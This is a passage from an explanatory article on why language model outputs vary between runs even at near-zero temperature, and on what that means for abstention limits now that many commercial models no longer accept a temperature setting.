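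Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, the total is 1,001. A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware splits up its sums. The same prompt to the same model can therefore produce a different answer depending on how busy the service is.

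These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens have such close scores that their order can reverse. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, describes how one reversal can change the rest of a response. Longer reasoning makes a reversal more likely. If each token had a 0.1% chance of one, a response of 100 tokens would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a response of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time.

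*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) tested for variation between runs on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature 0, a fixed random seed and the same inputs and hardware configuration. *M-GATE* cites it among studies in which accuracy changed by a few points between runs. Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements. The model's success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

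Street's temperature setting of 0.01 has nearly the same effect as zero. If two options have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the first becomes practically certain, while a split of 0.51 to 0.49 becomes about 98% to 2%. If the models applied the setting as requested, the spread he measured came mainly from near ties and from the provider's arithmetic. His 429-gram range for the paella shows how far apart answers can end up because of such small differences. Because the setting suppresses less likely options, the steady answers about the cheese sandwich don't show that the models gave other estimates a low probability. At a temperature of 1, their answers might have varied much more, though not necessarily around the right value.

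Spread measured at a temperature near zero is a poor basis for an abstention limit. It reveals some of the questions on which a model is almost evenly divided, but it is about the same whether the probabilities of two answers are 0.60 and 0.40 or 0.99 and 0.01. It may also change when a provider replaces its hardware or reorganises its servers, even if the model stays the same.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

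Developers often can't set the temperature of the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the setting from every request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so developers can't set their temperature. They can set it for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off. Token probabilities are also unavailable when a model uses reasoning, so a developer who wants semantic entropy from a reasoning model has to estimate it by counting sampled answers.

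Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7, later Opus models and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. It adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed for that model, which was released in June 2026. Street could not repeat his study at a temperature of 0.01 with these models, and nobody outside the companies can apply Cecere and colleagues' mix of temperatures to them.

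A fixed temperature helps with abstention because users can't change it and invalidate the limit on spread. But other settings can still affect the spread. For example, developers can choose how much effort a reasoning model spends on a request, and the Qwen3 experiments showed that reasoning can make wrong answers agree more. Anthropic changed how many tokens each effort level uses between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises developers to run new tests instead of keeping their old setting. A limit on spread also needs new tests after a model update, which take 2,000 requests with 200 past questions and ten answers to each.

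With open-weight models, the operator can still choose the temperature and can also keep the hardware and software unchanged. A hospital that runs its own model could therefore tune the temperature on its own cases, and the resulting limit would stay valid for longer as long as its patients and questions stayed similar. The hospital would give up some capability, because the best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones.
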